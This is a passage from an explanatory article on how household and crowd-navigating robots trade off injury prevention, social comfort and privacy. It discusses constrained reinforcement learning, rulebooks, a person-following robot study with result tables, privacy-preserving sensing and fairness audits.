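One solution is to relax a limit for a set penalty. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro search for the policy and the limits together, and penalize each relaxation. Suppose the family sets a penalty of 1 point for each extra second of video and 2 points for each extra collision per 1,000 cups. The careful way then scores 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 and the quick way 9.2 − 6 = 3.2, so the robot chooses the careful way and keeps an extra second of video. These penalties are weights again, but they apply only when a limit is exceeded.

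A strict order with thresholds gives the same answer, because it ranks video below injury and discomfort. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks, the approach that Wongpiromsarn extends. It assumes that a robot will sometimes have to break a rule, and designers therefore specify what the robot should do then.

Refusing to serve a hot drink is safe only if the robot hasn't picked up the cup. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot's duty to prevent harm continues after it abandons a task. If a new request arrives while the robot is holding a hot drink, it should put the drink somewhere safe first.

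### Who decides which limit gives way

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rules and set their order, and that the designer could then add a risk measure and a threshold to each rule. The designer would still have more power than it seems.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car approaches pedestrians at 15 metres per second. It can keep its speed, slow down slightly, brake to a stop or move a metre sideways out of its lane. Slowing down slightly makes a collision less severe but raises its probability from 0.1% to 1%, because some pedestrians think the car is giving way. Avoiding collisions always has the highest priority, but each of the four choices is best for some combination of risk measure and thresholds. The car keeps its speed if the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, and brakes or moves sideways if the designer accepts only a smaller chance.

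A regulator therefore has to decide how to measure injury and what threshold to set, as well as where to rank it. But people reasonably disagree about discomfort and privacy. Rulebooks can leave two rules unranked, so the woman could choose between a hovering robot and more video. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) offers a way to build this, by adapting a robot to its user only within the choices that its planning constraints leave open.

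### A robot that follows one person through a crowd

A study from August 2026 shows how far researchers have tested separate limits. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, trained a simulated robot to stay within 5 metres of one person among 39 others, in rooms up to 20 metres across. The reward depended only on whether the robot succeeded, hit something or lost the person. Three costs covered everything else:

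- **Following:** proportional to the distance beyond 1 metre from the person.
- **Other people:** proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into a safety region around anyone. The regions around people's predicted positions grew when recent predictions had been poor.
- **Obstacles:** proportional to how far the robot came inside a 0.5-metre margin.

The costs for people and obstacles had upper limits. The cost for following the person had a target instead, so its multiplier could become negative and push the robot back if it stayed too close. The target applies only on average, so a robot that crowded the person half the time and lagged far behind the other half could still meet it.

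The researchers compared the method with older planners and learning methods in 1,250 tests.

| Method | Success | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Lost the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 78.1% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Same network, one weighted reward | 71.6% | 12.8% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HEIGHT, an earlier learning method | 52.3% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Planner that optimises the next few moves | 31.0% | 30.1% | 12.6% | 26.3% |

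Two simpler planners succeeded in fewer than 18% of tests.

Changing the limits had predictable effects:

| Setting | Hit a person | Lost the person | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.8% | 10.1% | 2.54 m |
| Balanced | 10.7% | 5.8% | 2.35 m |
| Close following | 14.2% | 3.2% | 2.23 m |

Changing the weights had little of the intended effect. Doubling the weight on other people's safety reduced collisions with them only from 12.88% to 12.80%. Doubling the weight on following left the average distance at 2.26 metres and raised collisions with people to 15.44%. This is good evidence that engineers can control a robot more easily with limits than with weights, although the comparison covers only one doubling of each weight.

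The cautious robot seems to have avoided people partly by running into furniture and walls. The balanced setting had the lowest overall collision rate, so the cautious robot must have hit obstacles in more than 7% of tests, compared with 5.4% for the balanced one.

Even the balanced robot hit someone in about one test in nine. The limits covered intrusions but not collisions, and the published measures don't show whether the trained robot met each limit. It hit someone in 32.6% of tests with crowds that moved in groups, which it had not encountered in training. A real robot completed 7 of 10 runs. Gong and colleagues attribute the failures to missed obstacles, misjudged walls and a person who walked faster than the robot could drive.

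The study shows that one policy can learn under three separate limits. But two concern collisions and the third concerns keeping up with someone, so they don't cover all three kinds of harm. No limit covered privacy, and nobody asked people how close they wanted the robot to be.

### Tracking people to avoid hitting them

The clearest conflict is between preventing injury and protecting privacy. Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) write in *Robots as AI Double Agents* that "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you".

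The SARA shield experiments suggest how much output a robot would lose by not tracking people. The simulated arm achieved 92.6% of its unshielded output with body tracking, but only 38.5% at a constant low speed, which requires no information about people. The gap is only a rough indication, because allowing gentle contact also contributed to the higher figure, and the slow arm could still injure someone with a sharp tool.

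A compromise is to slow down only when somebody is near. This gave 64.5% but has the same problem with sharp tools. A simple presence sensor might be enough for this and would not have to record what anyone was doing.

Other sensors could reduce the conflict. Thumm and colleagues note that SARA shield also works with laser scanners or depth cameras in place of motion tracking. A laser scanner that measures distances in a single horizontal plane records no faces or medicine labels, and Gong and colleagues' real robot used one to find people. But a scanner at shin height would miss a hand reaching out from an armchair.

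A depth camera can see the hand, and people regard it as more private than a colour camera. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, and 77% thought colour images could violate privacy. They more often saw depth images as protecting it. But depth images protect privacy only partly, because they can reveal the shape of a room, and Shome and colleagues cite evidence that movement alone can identify a person.

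In a second survey, of 149 people, Huang and colleagues found that respondents wanted lower image resolution as the robot came closer to something private. Beyond 3 metres, the most common choice for an image without private information was 32 by 32 pixels. Within 45 centimetres, most answers were 16 by 16 or 8 by 8. This seems to clash with safety, because the robot needs to locate a hand most precisely when the hand is close.

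The conflict between privacy and physical safety may be smaller than it looks. With a camera view 60 degrees wide, each pixel in an image 32 pixels wide covers about 11 centimetres at 3 metres, and each pixel in an image 16 pixels wide covers about 3 centimetres at 0.4 metres. A shield could perhaps add a few centimetres to its margin and still work. Engineers would have to test this, because the surveys measured only preferences. The respondents' average age was about 27.

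Software can also hide private things in an image. In *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025), an indoor robot had to hide all people, laptops and medications. The tea robot would need to locate the woman's hand before the software hid her, and pass only the coordinates to the shield. If a blanket covered her hand, the robot might move its camera for a better view. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that a closer view can capture information unrelated to the task.

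Shome and colleagues also show why a privacy weight is a weak safeguard. Their planner multiplies the length of any stretch of path where the camera sees a private area by a weight w, and divides the length of every other stretch by w. With w = 2, a metre of path with a private area in view counts as 2 metres and any other metre counts as half a metre, so the robot avoids looking at private areas. If someone makes the weight negative, the robot prefers paths where it can watch people. In their simulations, this change sometimes made paths only slightly longer, so an owner might not notice it.

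### When privacy or distance makes the robot less helpful

A more private route can be slower. In *PANav*, Yu, Kasaei and Cao (2024) had a vision-language model choose routes for a robot carrying things like medicine or a confidential file through office buildings. Its routes scored 35% to 53% lower on privacy risk than the shortest routes, but were 47% to 62% longer. The score came from the floor plan, so it doesn't measure what anyone saw. With a detour like this, the tea robot would arrive later, with colder tea.

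A robot that keeps its distance is also less able to help. In the person-following study, the cautious robot lost track of the person it was following about three times as often as the close one. A robot that stays 2.5 metres behind a woman with a walking frame intrudes less, but it can't steady her if she stumbles. The right distance depends on whether she is likely to need help, which is private health information.

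### Checking for unfairness without storing personal details

To find out whether the robot serves deaf residents less often, someone has to know who is deaf. Deleting that information protects privacy but can hide discrimination.

Two checks don't need such details. One is to count deliveries by room, and the other is to test the robot before sale by changing only the description of the person. But neither would show that the robot had gradually started to neglect deaf residents in particular.

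Differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics, could let the manufacturer check whether thousands of deaf residents across many homes are served fairly without learning much about any of them. In a home with only three deaf residents, the noise would hide almost any unfairness. An inspector or carer who already knows the residents could instead compare the counts by room, so the robot would not need to store who is deaf.

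### No published test of all three limits

A search of research preprints in early December 2026 found no robot trained or tested under physical, social and privacy limits together. The search didn't cover news or company announcements, so a manufacturer may have run such a test without publishing it as research.

Recent overviews suggest why the gap exists. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robots that use large AI models, finds that privacy protections are split among sensors that collect less data, planners that consider privacy, and training that keeps data local. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, privacy and fairness as separate dimensions of governance. Tsai and colleagues, whose main example is a robot carrying a hot drink, consider privacy and wider social harms only when they lead to physical harm.

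Adding a fourth cost, such as seconds of video, to the person-following robot would be fairly easy, but testing whether the robot then protected people would be harder. In the same trial, researchers would have to measure contact forces, ask participants how they felt and have an outsider try to learn something about them from the robot's data.
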